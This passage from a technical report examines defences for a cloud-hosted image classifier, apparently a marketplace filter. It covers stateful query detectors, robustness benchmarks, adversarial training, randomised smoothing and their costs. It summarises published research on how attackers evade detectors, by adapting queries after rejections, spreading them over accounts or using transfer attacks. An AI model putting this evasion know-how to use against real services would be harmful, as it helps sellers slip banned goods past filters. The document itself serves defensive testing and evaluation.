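| AWS's batch test | Nothing at upload; it can reveal a wave of standard PGD images | None | None, because it runs afterwards |

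## Can the endpoint detect an attack from its history of requests?

An endpoint can often detect a query attack by comparing each upload with earlier ones, because most such attacks send hundreds of nearly identical images. This method, called stateful detection, stops many ordinary attacks. Attackers who adapt to its rejections have got past several versions, and it can't detect a transfer attack that needs only one upload. The tests described below all used local models. No known study has tested stateful detection in cloud functions, where separate instances make it harder to keep a shared history.

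### One history per account

A stateful detector summarizes each uploaded image in a short fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little. It stores these fingerprints and measures how similar each new one is to the earlier ones. If a new fingerprint is too similar to a stored one, the service responds, for example by rejecting the upload or closing the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector of this kind with a separate store for each account. Their fingerprint is a list of 256 numbers from a small neural network. They trained the network to give a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies similar fingerprints, and to give different pictures distant ones. For a new fingerprint $e$, the detector finds the 50 nearest fingerprints $e_1, \dots, e_{50}$ from the same account and computes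 their average distance:

$$D = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\|e - e_j\|_2.$$

If $D$ falls below a threshold, the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, sent in random order, would trigger an alarm.

Attacks were compared by the number of alarms they triggered, since the attacker loses an account with each one. Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms. The label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered one alarm per 51 queries, the highest rate possible for this detector, because it needs 50 earlier uploads for comparison and clears the history after each alarm. Disguising the queries helped the attacker. The best disguise, produced by a neural network trained for the purpose, reduced the count to 97 alarms.

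Faster attacks have since made those 50 undetected queries a serious weakness. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues fooled the protected classifier with an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. At the $5 per account assumed earlier, that costs $10 to $105, compared with $1,440 for 288 accounts. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues needed about 20 queries on commercial services, so it would finish before this detector could raise its first alarm.

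### Blacklight: one history for everyone

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each upload with uploads from all accounts, so attackers can't switch accounts to avoid being compared with their earlier uploads. Making that many comparisons with neural fingerprints would be slow, so it uses hashes, which are numbers computed from data by a function that is practically impossible to reverse.

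Blacklight first rounds the colour values to levels 50 intensity steps apart, which removes most small changes. It then puts the values in one long row and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for larger images) together with a secret value. The 50 largest hashes form the image's fingerprint. Blacklight flags an upload if more than 25 of these hashes match those of any earlier upload.

If an attacker moves every value in a small image by one intensity step, about one value in 50 crosses a rounding cut-off, so a run of 20 values stays the same about 67% of the time. About 33 of the 50 hashes should then match, which is enough to raise an alarm.

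The service rejects flagged uploads and leaves the account open, so a false alarm blocks one upload from an honest user. In tests with five attacks on four image tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, though Boundary Attack took up to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%.

The same researchers compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who continued after each alarm:

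| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen and colleagues | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, Chen and colleagues | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The older detector could not have flagged more than 2% of queries, because it clears its history after each alarm. Its low flag rates therefore matter only if new accounts are easy to get. They often are, which is a good argument for a shared store.

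Blacklight clears its own store about once a day to save space. An attacker could pause after each rejection and resume after the next reset, but the fastest attack in the tests would have needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years. An attack that used 20 queries would take at most 20 days.

It is also unclear how well Blacklight would detect such a short attack. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated short attacks by keeping only ten queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight detected 95% of the shortened score-based NES attacks, but only 48% of the shortened Boundary attacks and 31% of the shortened label-only NES attacks. These rates are a rough guide at best, since a real ten-query attack would choose its queries differently.

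### What a rejection reveals

An attacker learns from a rejection that two images are too similar to pass the detector, and from a normal answer that they aren't. Feng and colleagues used this information to adapt six query attacks so that successive images were different enough to pass but still similar enough to be useful. This works because the attacker can also learn from images that aren't near-copies, although each answer may be less informative.

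The table gives their results against Blacklight on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.05. Without adaptation, all five attacks had a 0% success rate, but these runs stopped at the first rejection. SurFree is a label-only attack from 2021 that searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest.

| Adapted attack | Goal | Success | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---:|---:|
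| NES | Chosen label | 100% | 10,551 |
| SurFree | Any wrong label | 93% | 1,006 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Chosen label | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 38% | 4,262 |

According to the paper's summary, attack success rose from almost 0% to almost 100% against four stateful defences. This describes the best attack on each defence, and it fits Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA well. It fits the other two less well. Ordinary SurFree already succeeded 91% of the time against one of them, a malware detector. Ordinary attacks spread over several accounts defeated the other, the detector by Chen and colleagues.

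Adapting the attacks required more queries but added little expense. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at less than $1 to about $18 per image at the prices of commercial services.

A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. It raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why false alarms and missed attacks are linked. In the simplest version of their model, each natural upload is a number close to its own whole number. The detector rounds each upload and raises an alarm if two give the same result. If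 the attacker adds noise with standard deviation $\beta$, the detection rate is limited by

$$\text{detection rate} \le 1 - 2\big(1 - \Phi(1/(2\beta))\big)(1 - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the limit is 95% for $\beta = 0.25$, 68% for $\beta = 0.5$ and 38% for $\beta = 1$. To detect more widely spaced queries, the detector has to treat a wider range of images as similar, and some of those will be natural uploads. The same pattern appeared when Hooda and colleagues ran Blacklight and PIHA on large collections of photographs.

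The endpoint could also reveal less. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying an account's closure so that the attacker can't tell which query caused it. Feng and colleagues considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, but an honest user who sent the same picture twice could then get a wrong answer. The marketplace could use one refusal message for both banned goods and suspected attacks, though neither study tested this. An attacking seller would then learn less from each refusal, but so would honest sellers.

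### Looking at the whole sequence

Newer detectors look for patterns across many uploads. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each upload to the most similar earlier one, forming a network of related images. Attacks create large, dense groups in this network because each round sends many variations of the current image before moving on. The detector adds up the similarities within each group, picks out groups with unusually high totals and uses a neural network to check their shape.

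The adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The detector's average false positive rate was 0.04%. However, it needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight, so the shortest attacks might finish before it detects them. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports much faster detection, with a detection rate of 97% with three queries and 99% with five. It uses a fingerprint from a retrained version of CLIP, a public model that matches images with text.

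In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang responded to the adaptive attacks with a two-stage detector, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The first stage collects similar uploads, using a version of Blacklight's fingerprint with coarser rounding and a random element that makes matches harder to predict. This stage is deliberately lenient, so it also collects many harmless images.

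The next stage examines how the classifier's confidence changes over time. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence in the original label tends to drift. In a set of similar but harmless photographs, it should vary without a pattern. The detector checks this with the Ljung–Box test, whose standard formula is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of uploads, $r_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ uploads apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. If the confidence falls by the same amount at each of 15 uploads, $r_1$ is 0.8. With $h = 1$, $Q$ is then about 11.7, which would occur by chance about 0.06% of the time. If the scores are scattered and $r_1$ is only 0.1, $Q$ is about 0.18, which is unremarkable. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when the chance is below 2.5%. The service can use its own internal scores, so the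 test works even if the endpoint returns only labels.

Across five attacks, the true positive rate averaged 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The false positive rate averaged 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. The abstract gives 0.06 as the maximum false positive rate, but the detailed results list a false positive rate of 0.09 and a true positive rate of 0.98 for Boundary Attack on ImageNet.

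The evidence that the detector works against adaptive attackers is weaker. In tests on 20 images from each dataset, adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but these were the two least successful attacks in the ImageNet table above. The versions used by Lee and colleagues also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98%. A stronger test would use adapted versions of NES, Square Attack and SurFree, and an attacker who knew that the detector examined the scores over time.

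The detector is also limited by its speed, since it needs at least 15 similar uploads before it can test the scores, and on ImageNet it took about 45 queries on average to identify an attack.

### Video frames and other similar uploads

The 6% false positive rate is hard to apply to a real service because the paper defines it in two ways. If it is the share of harmless uploads that the detector flags, and the marketplace received a million photographs, 1,000 of them from attacks, there would be about 60,000 false alarms. If it is the share of flagged uploads that are harmless, and the detector caught all 1,000 attack uploads, there would be only about 64. Under the second definition, the 6% rate wouldn't carry over to a marketplace anyway, because it depends on how common attacks were in the test.

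Lee and colleagues also tested sequences of 50 successive images from a fixed camera. Blacklight with its standard settings flagged 100 of 100 sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet test. The new detector flagged none in either. This is strong evidence that looking at scores helps, although with only 100 sequences per test, the true rate at which the new detector flags them could be as high as about 4%.

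The method assumes that the score for each ordinary frame is unrelated to the score before it. In real footage the scores may be related, for example as night falls or a car slowly leaves the picture. The confidence in "car" would then drift much as it does in an attack, and the test could raise a false alarm.

The marketplace would receive similar photographs for ordinary reasons. A seller may photograph thirty shirts on the same table, and many sellers may use the same manufacturer's picture. Plain backgrounds can also cause matches, which is why Blacklight uses longer runs for MNIST digits. The hardest case is an honest seller who crops or brightens a rejected photograph and tries again, because each upload does depend on the previous answer. Exact copies are easier to handle because the function can return the earlier answer without running the model, which gives an attacker no new information.

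### When each instance has its own history

A cloud function complicates all this because its instances don't share memory. Suppose 50 instances share the traffic evenly and at random, and each compares an upload only with those it has handled itself. A query with 20 similar predecessors meets at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20} = 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

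The effect of keeping separate histories depends on how the service responds to a match. Over an attack of 20 similar queries, separate histories would produce about three matches on average, compared with 19 for a shared history. If the service only rejects matching uploads, most of the queries still get through. But the chance of at least one match is about 99%, so a service that closes the account at the first match would catch nearly every such attack made from a single account.

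Detectors that need many similar uploads would be weakened more. Lee and colleagues require 15, which the average instance would receive only after the attacker had sent about 750. An instance's history is also lost when the platform shuts it down.

A shared database avoids these gaps. The instances must also use the same secret value for hashing, or their fingerprints won't match. Each function should save a query's fingerprint before searching for matches, since otherwise two similar queries sent at the same moment could both be checked before either is saved.

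The search itself can be fast. Blacklight compared an upload with 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds on a desktop server. A cloud function would also have to query a database over the network for every upload, which adds delay.

Price may be a bigger obstacle. If a database charges $0.20 per million reads and $1 per million writes, and stores each hash separately, Blacklight's 50 hashes per image would cost $10 for reads and $50 for writes per million uploads. The $60 total is about six times the $10 estimated earlier for running the classifier. A database rented by the hour could be cheaper for a busy service. Storage costs little, because a million fingerprints take up less than 2 GB.

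The store also holds data about users. Hashes protect privacy better than photographs because nobody can easily rebuild the picture from them, but they still show when two accounts have uploaded nearly the same image. Deleting the hashes daily limits this risk but makes it harder to detect attackers who spread their requests over several days.

### Attacks that leave no sequence

The endpoint cannot detect a transfer attack by comparing requests, because the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, as do Li, Shan and colleagues.

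If the attacker trains the surrogate on the endpoint's answers, those earlier queries may reveal the attack. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector called SEAT that forced attackers to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. An attacker who builds a surrogate from public weights leaves no such trace, and neither does a seller who tries different photographs of the item. Chen and colleagues note that their CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who would accept any misclassification would find one after about 13 ordinary images.

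Chen and colleagues recommend combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images made with several other models. In their test, this reduced the error rate on transferred FGSM images from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The transfer attacks were from 2017 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how well the training would withstand the much stronger attacks developed since.

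Rate limits at the gateway work whether or not the images are similar, and separate instances don't weaken them. With a limit of 100 uploads per account per day, attacks would take this long:

| Queries needed | One account | Twenty accounts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | No delay | No delay |
| 20 | No delay | No delay |
| 1,000 | 10 days | Half a day |
| 2,500 | 25 days | Just over a day |
| 2.7 million | 74 years | 3.7 years |

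The limit also caps what one account can add to the owner's bill. But any limit high enough for an active seller will allow a 20-query attack, and attackers can get around a lower one by using more accounts.

Account checks make those extra accounts more expensive. The marketplace could require a verified phone number or payment card, or limit new accounts to a few uploads a day. A shared history complements these checks because it can reveal that several new accounts are sending versions of the same photograph. Against a transfer attack, the checks help mainly afterwards. If a buyer reports the banned item, the marketplace can close the account, and the seller must pay to set up another before trying again.

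## What do the standard robustness benchmarks measure?

RobustBench, the main public benchmark, measures how often a classifier still gives the right label when an attacker who has its weights may change every colour value by a small, fixed amount. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched it in 2020. Under these attacks, its leading models keep about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet, while ordinary models keep none. Apart from a few commercial results recalled for comparison, this section's evidence comes from models that researchers ran locally. No known benchmark sends images to a classifier in a cloud function.

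### AutoAttack

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Before then, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose and tuned the attacks themselves, and many chose weak ones. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and others asked them to use several different attacks and to verify that each had converged. AutoAttack became popular, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains, because it does both automatically and with fixed settings. It contains these attacks:

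- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best image found so far.
- APGD-T searches in the same way but uses a different loss and aims at one wrong label after another.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit.
- Square Attack is the random search described earlier, which uses scores but no gradient.

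An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly before any attack and under all four attacks.

Using different losses matters because some models defeat one loss by accident. Suppose a model scores a photograph 10 for "panda", 8 for "bear" and 2 for "ostrich", which gives "panda" a confidence of 88%. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, all the labels stay the same, but the confidence in "panda" comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the usual loss and its gradient to zero. APGD-CE then has no direction to follow. APGD-T uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides by the spread of the scores. Its basic form is

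$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the panda this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25, with or without the multiplication. The basic formula needs three labels and the targeted version needs four, so the marketplace can't run standard AutoAttack on its two-label filter without replacing this loss.

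Square Attack may still succeed against a defence that hides the gradient completely. Combining attacks also helps to detect a model that has learned to resist only the attack used in its training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes this risk.

A tutorial by Croce and colleagues uses 50 CIFAR-10 images to show how measured robustness depends on the attack. The model labelled 46 of them correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD left 29 correct, APGD-CE left 27, and a second attack with the DLR loss left 26. The sample is too small to measure the model's accuracy, but it shows that PGD alone missed some adversarial images. AutoAttack has also lowered published figures, reducing one 2020 defence's robust accuracy from a reported 58% to 53.42%. *RobustBench* cites a large-scale study in which AutoAttack gave lower figures than the original papers for almost all the defences tested.

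### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks models separately for each set of images and each perturbation limit. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack. The table gives the top-ranked model in each category, with its accuracy on clean images and under attack.

| Images | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
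| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture, with 100 labels) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These models still led the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings under L∞ limits in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed their ranks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) points out that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The next table shows, for each year, the best robust accuracy among the listed models published by the end of that year.

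| Year | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 38.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 59.68% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 record has risen by about eight points since the launch year, and the ImageNet record by more than 21. For comparison, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* gives 44% for the 2017 CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues.

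RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have a usable gradient, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules exclude JPEG compression, random resizing and diffusion purification, most of which did poorly against adaptive attacks. The leaderboard therefore scores the classifier but not the checks around it.

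Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, researchers can design a defence that happens to do well against it. Croce and colleagues therefore invite adaptive attacks and record the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which changes which model ranks first. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse at the top with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. On the leaderboard, the same method scores 73.10% and 58.92%, presumably because stronger attacks lowered its accuracy.

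### How the leading models train

Nearly all the leaders use adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current version of the model and then trains it on the altered images. In the notation used earlier for PGD, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which PGD approximates. The minimum outside is ordinary training, with the loss averaged over altered images.

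In the linear model, the attack has an exact solution, which moves the score towards the wrong answer by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, or 2.36 in the earlier example. Training therefore scores every image as if it were 2.36 closer to the decision boundary. It can compensate by moving correct answers further from the boundary or by reducing $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. Many small weights add up to a large sum, so training favours dropping them even when each carries a little information about the label. This probably explains part of the loss in clean accuracy, and it fits the finding that adversarially trained networks rely less on fragile features.

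Adversarial training needs far more images than ordinary training. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the current leader on 300 million synthetic ones made by image generators. They also made the network larger. To see how far this approach can go, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images and fitted the loss with the formula

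$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. A fuller version also accounts for the quality of the synthetic images. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the leader's training took. An extrapolation that long is speculative, and a better training method would change the curve.

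Perfect accuracy may not be possible. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had made against their best model. They estimate that about 10% of such images no longer fit their original label, so people misclassify them too. In a 32 × 32 pixel image, a change of 8/255 can apparently alter a horse so much that people no longer label it a horse.

The best published result on ImageNet is 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses, more than 11 points above the leaderboard's top entry. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, achieved it by training a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computing needed, they trained first on images of 112 × 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step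 attack. In tests on a smaller network, shrinking the images saved 75% of the computing in the first stage and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

### What robustness costs

Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust models were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average drop in clean accuracy was 7.6 points at a perturbation limit of 8/255, though most of those comparisons used models with similar rather than identical architectures. Both averages include old models. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% on clean images, 4.6 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data.

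A developer can recover some accuracy by running an ordinary network and a robust one together. A method called MixedNUTS does this and reaches 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet, but the function has to run both networks for every upload.

Estimates of how much computation adversarial training adds vary widely. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation for each training step by nine, and Wang, Li and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), put the increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times. The lower figures are more plausible for the usual ten-step attack, because the computation grows with the number of steps. More images and larger networks also raise the total.

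Once trained, a robust model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same architecture. The smaller robust models also fit easily in a cloud function (see table). Parameter counts for the first three robust models come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). File sizes assume four bytes per parameter, and accuracies are for ImageNet at 4/255.

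| Model | Parameters | File size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 76.52% | 0% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 22.8 million | 91 MB | 72.56% | 48.08% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | 28.6 million | 114 MB | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| Swin-B | 87.8 million | 351 MB | 76.62% | 55.90% |
| Swin-L, the leader | About 200 million | About 800 MB | 78.62% | 59.68% |

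The two smallest robust models could fit in Lambda's 250 MB zip package if the machine-learning library is compact. Swin-B and Swin-L need a container. Swin-L does roughly eight times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50. If running time rises in proportion, the earlier estimate of $10 per million requests becomes about $80.

A developer can download these models instead of training one. Attackers can download them too, but the benchmark already tests against attackers who have the weights. The score no longer applies after the developer retrains the model on product photographs, because ordinary retraining can undo some of the robustness.

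Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues compare the cost of mistakes with and without a robust model. If every mistake costs the same, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of uploads are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to break even. Their formula assumes that the robust model handles attacked images as well as clean ones. Using its robust accuracy $r$ instead, the robust model is worthwhile when

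$$c_a\, p\, r > c_n\,(1-p)\,z,$$

where $p$ is the share of uploads that are attacks, $z$ is the loss in clean accuracy, and $c_a$ and $c_n$ are the costs of a successful attack and an ordinary mistake. This assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Bunzel's ImageNet averages are $z = 8.5\%$ and $r = 46.7\%$. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a successful attack would have to cost about 1,800 times as much as an ordinary mistake. If one upload in 100 is an attack, the ratio falls to 18. A filter with two labels may well lose less accuracy than a model with a thousand, which would lower both ratios.

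### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can show that a model is vulnerable but can't prove that it is safe. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for ImageNet in 2019, gives a proof for small L2 changes. The service makes many copies of an upload, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise for each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the most common label would win at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p_A$ is more than half, then no change with an L2 norm below

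$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The guarantee holds against any attack, known or unknown, within an L2 radius of 0.58, but that radius is small. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it allows the attacker to change about one colour value in seven by a single intensity step. Changing every value by 4/255, as RobustBench allows on ImageNet, has an L2 norm of 6.1, more than ten times the radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover changes of that size, or the larger ones that make a photograph visibly grainy.

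Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled at a radius of 0.5, with a model that was 67% accurate on clean images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and others raised the certified figure to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

The service can't try all possible noise, so it estimates $p_A$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Returning a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies and the same error limit, a two-label filter can answer if at least 67 copies get the same label, and must otherwise abstain.

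Each of these model runs adds to the cloud function's bill. The figures in the table are again for a hypothetical function with 2 GB of memory that takes 0.3 seconds per run and processes the copies one at a time.

| Copies per upload | Time per upload | Price per million uploads |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | $10 |
| 100 | 30 seconds | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.3 hours | $1 million |

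Lambda's standard 15-minute limit per call rules out the last row unless the developer splits the copies across many calls, which would shorten the wait but not lower the price. Smoothing also makes a denial-of-wallet attack more damaging, because each upload costs the owner as much as 100 or more ordinary ones.

### Benchmarks closer to a remote attack

An outsider can't see the model's weights, so benchmarks for query and transfer attacks are closer to the seller's situation. BlackboxBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023, runs more than two dozen query attacks and 30 transfer attacks under the same conditions on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. For query attacks, it records the success rate and the number of queries. The transfer benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, whose results appear earlier, compares only transfer attacks. Both benchmarks mainly rank attacks, so they help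 a developer choose which attacks to test with but don't score the developer's own model.

PubDef, a defence proposed by Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues in 2023, has a test built around remote attackers. They argue that a private model's most likely attacker would download a public model and transfer adversarial images from it. They train the private model on images transferred from a few public models, then test it with 24 public surrogates and 11 attack algorithms. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the model kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model in the test. Its clean accuracy was 78%, only two points below that of an undefended model.

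The marketplace could accept a loss of two points much more easily than a loss of eight. But PubDef protects against a narrower threat, because it assumes that the weights stay secret and that the attacker doesn't send a series of queries. Query-based attacks would need a separate defence, such as stateful detection. Stronger transfer attacks have also appeared since 2023, and PubDef's figures don't include them.

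Some robustness benchmarks involve no attacker. ImageNet-C applies ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression to photographs, at five levels of severity. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for it, where an adversarially trained model can rank below an ordinary one. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 39.48% of the corrupted images correctly, while an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 classifies 36.09% correctly. In another test by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 74.4% accurate in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark.

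ImageNet-C is closer than AutoAttack to the crude noise that fooled commercial services in 2019. But it measures average accuracy under random corruption, so it doesn't account for a seller who tries several corruptions and keeps whichever one gets past the classifier.

| Test | What the attacker has | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | The model's weights | Accuracy within a fixed limit |
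| BlackboxBench | Answers to queries, or a surrogate | Attack success and number of queries |
| PubDef's test | Public surrogate models | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
| ImageNet-C | There is no attacker | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |

### Why a score doesn't carry over to an endpoint

RobustBench is a harsher test than a cloud endpoint in one respect, because its attacker has the model's weights. Results on adversarially trained WideResNet-50 models suggest how much this matters. AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, fools the RobustBench version on about 44% of the images it first labels correctly. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues did only slightly better, at 48.5%, with 1,000 queries and a limit about three times as large. The comparison is rough because the two networks and sets of images may differ.

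Theory also suggests that an attacker who sees only labels should rarely do better than AutoAttack, which has access to the model's weights, given the same model, images and perturbation limit. Liu and colleagues prove that label-only attacks such as RayS approach the result of FGSM as the number of queries grows, and FGSM is usually weaker than the attacks in AutoAttack.

RobustBench resizes and crops ImageNet photographs before the attack, then applies the perturbation directly to the result, without saving it as an image file. A real endpoint preprocesses the image after the attack. This may weaken the perturbation, but it may also allow an image-scaling attack, which no RobustBench score covers. The marketplace's photographs and labels also differ from ImageNet's, so even the clean accuracy will not be the same.

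The benchmark also leaves out rate limits and request histories, which can hinder a query attack even if the model's robust accuracy is 0%. But a request history may help less than expected. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, the stateful detector with a shared history, detected none of their attacks.

### Do small changes represent real attackers?

Critics object that real attackers, such as the marketplace seller, rarely have to keep their changes small. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because changes elsewhere in the system can manage the risk more cheaply. They say researchers have no readily available benchmark for whole systems, and they want threat models closer to real use. The results on commercial services support the objection, since random noise did better than the average carefully computed transfer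 attack.

The limits are also somewhat arbitrary. A change of 8/255 is too small to represent what the seller can do to an image, but on tiny CIFAR-10 pictures it is sometimes large enough to change what people see.

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that a small limit is a controlled minimum test. An attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so a model's accuracy can't rise as the limit grows. If an attacker with the weights can fool a model on every image at 4/255, they can also do so at any higher limit. A fixed limit also lets researchers compare defences from different years, which they couldn't do if they each chose their own idea of a realistic attack. Raff and colleagues themselves see value in a "lab" threat model for studying what models can and can't do.

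Some robustness also carries over to other kinds of change, though the fog results show that this benefit has limits. RobustBench lists robustness to unseen perturbations among the benefits of work on small-norm attacks. The billion-parameter model by Wang, Li and colleagues was trained only against L∞ changes, but it beat earlier models trained that way by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes.

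The reply justifies using the benchmark to reject models, but a high score is much weaker evidence that an endpoint is safe. If a model scores 60% at 4/255, its accuracy is at most 60% against an attacker who has the weights and can change the image by more than 4/255. The seller can also make larger changes but lacks the weights, so the model's accuracy against the seller could be higher or lower than 60%.

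## How should a deployed endpoint be tested?

The owner of an endpoint should attack a private copy of the whole function, first with full knowledge of the model and then with only the access an outsider has. Most advice on this comes from researchers who tested defences on local models, not in cloud functions.

### Before the first attack

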